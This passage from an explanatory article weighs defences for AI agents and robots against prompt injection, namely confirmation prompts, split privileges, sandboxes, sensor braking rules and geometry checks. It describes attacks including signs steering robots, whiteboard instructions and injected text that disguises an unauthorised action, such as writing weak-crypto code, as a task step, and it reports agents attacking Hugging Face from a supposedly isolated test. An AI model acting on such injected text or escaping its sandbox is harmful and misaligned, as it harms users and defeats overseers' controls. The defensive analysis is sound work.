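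The software can ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as payments, deletions or messages to new recipients. The confirmation window should show the exact action, because a misled model may describe it as harmless. But frequent requests slow the user down and encourage careless approval. If an agent asks 20 times a day and encounters one attack every 100 days, only one request in 2,000 is malicious. Neither *SecPO* nor *Repeat-After-Me* measured how often users would notice a malicious request.

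A developer can also separate privileges, for example by using two models. One reads the untrusted page but has no tools, and returns only specified facts, such as a price. The other can use tools but never sees the page. A malicious image might still cause the first model to return a false price, but an instruction in the image to delete a file couldn't directly reach the second. This design works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow a guide on a web page, or when every click depends on the latest screenshot.

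A *sandbox* limits the files, accounts and network connections available to the agent. An agent can't copy a private key from a virtual machine that doesn't contain one. But the agent needs some access to do useful work, and an attacker can misuse it. Sandboxes can also fail. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite three examples from 2026, including the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a supposedly isolated test. The success rates in *SecPO* are for the trained model, so they don't show how much protection a sandbox or separate privileges would add.

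### Sensors and fixed rules for robots

A robot can use a distance sensor to check the model's command. Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and takes 0.2 seconds to react. It needs

vt + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) ≈ 0.86 metres

to stop. A fixed rule could apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is less than a metre ahead, whatever the model says. This should stop a sign from directing the robot into another vehicle, as the signs in the tests by Burbano and colleagues tried to do. Burbano and colleagues did not measure how many collisions such a rule would prevent.

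A rule that stops the robot for every nearby object may also leave it stuck in a crowd or unable to pass through a narrow doorway. If the developer relaxes the rule to avoid this, the robot has less room to stop.

A distance sensor can't tell whether a speed limit is genuine or whether a drone is following the right car. A car that remembers signs can compensate for missed detections, but it may also remember a false sign. Using several sensors helps only if the same attack doesn't fool all of them, and the striped patterns tested at the University of Florida affected several sensors.

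Checking that an object is physically real doesn't solve the problem either. Li and Chen checked across consecutive camera frames whether an object's position, size and angle changed naturally as the camera moved, but attacks still succeeded about 51% of the time. A separate check for floating text and other implausible geometry lowered the rate to 39–42%. A malicious instruction on a real whiteboard can pass both checks because the whiteboard's geometry is normal.

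### Harmful actions that look ordinary

The main argument for defending the whole system is that a misled model causes no direct harm until someone or something acts on its output. In AgentHijack, Liu and colleagues got the target text from the model in 84.5% of cases but changed the computer's state in only 20.3%. Limits on actions can also stop attacks that no filter recognises. This matters if Schneier on Security is right that developers are getting better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases but can't prevent it in general.

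The main objection is that many harmful actions look like ordinary ones. A shopping agent has to buy something, so a spending limit won't stop it from choosing the attacker's product at a normal price. A robot told to clear a table has to pick things up, and its safety rules may not identify which object the robot's owner wanted to keep.

The attacks that still worked against SecPO support this objection. Chen, Peng and colleagues examined 147 of them and found that the injected text often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a project file, the tests also required a new program that used a weak cryptographic function. The agent wrote and ran the program, then completed the repair. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks in the test with 12 kinds of task, the agent still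 completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

This also makes the benefit of combining defences harder to estimate. Suppose 8.8% of attacks get past the trained model and an action check stops 80% of all attacks. If the two defences failed independently, about 1.8% of attacks would get past both. But the action check will probably have the most trouble catching attacks disguised as part of the task, so the true rate could be much closer to 8.8%.
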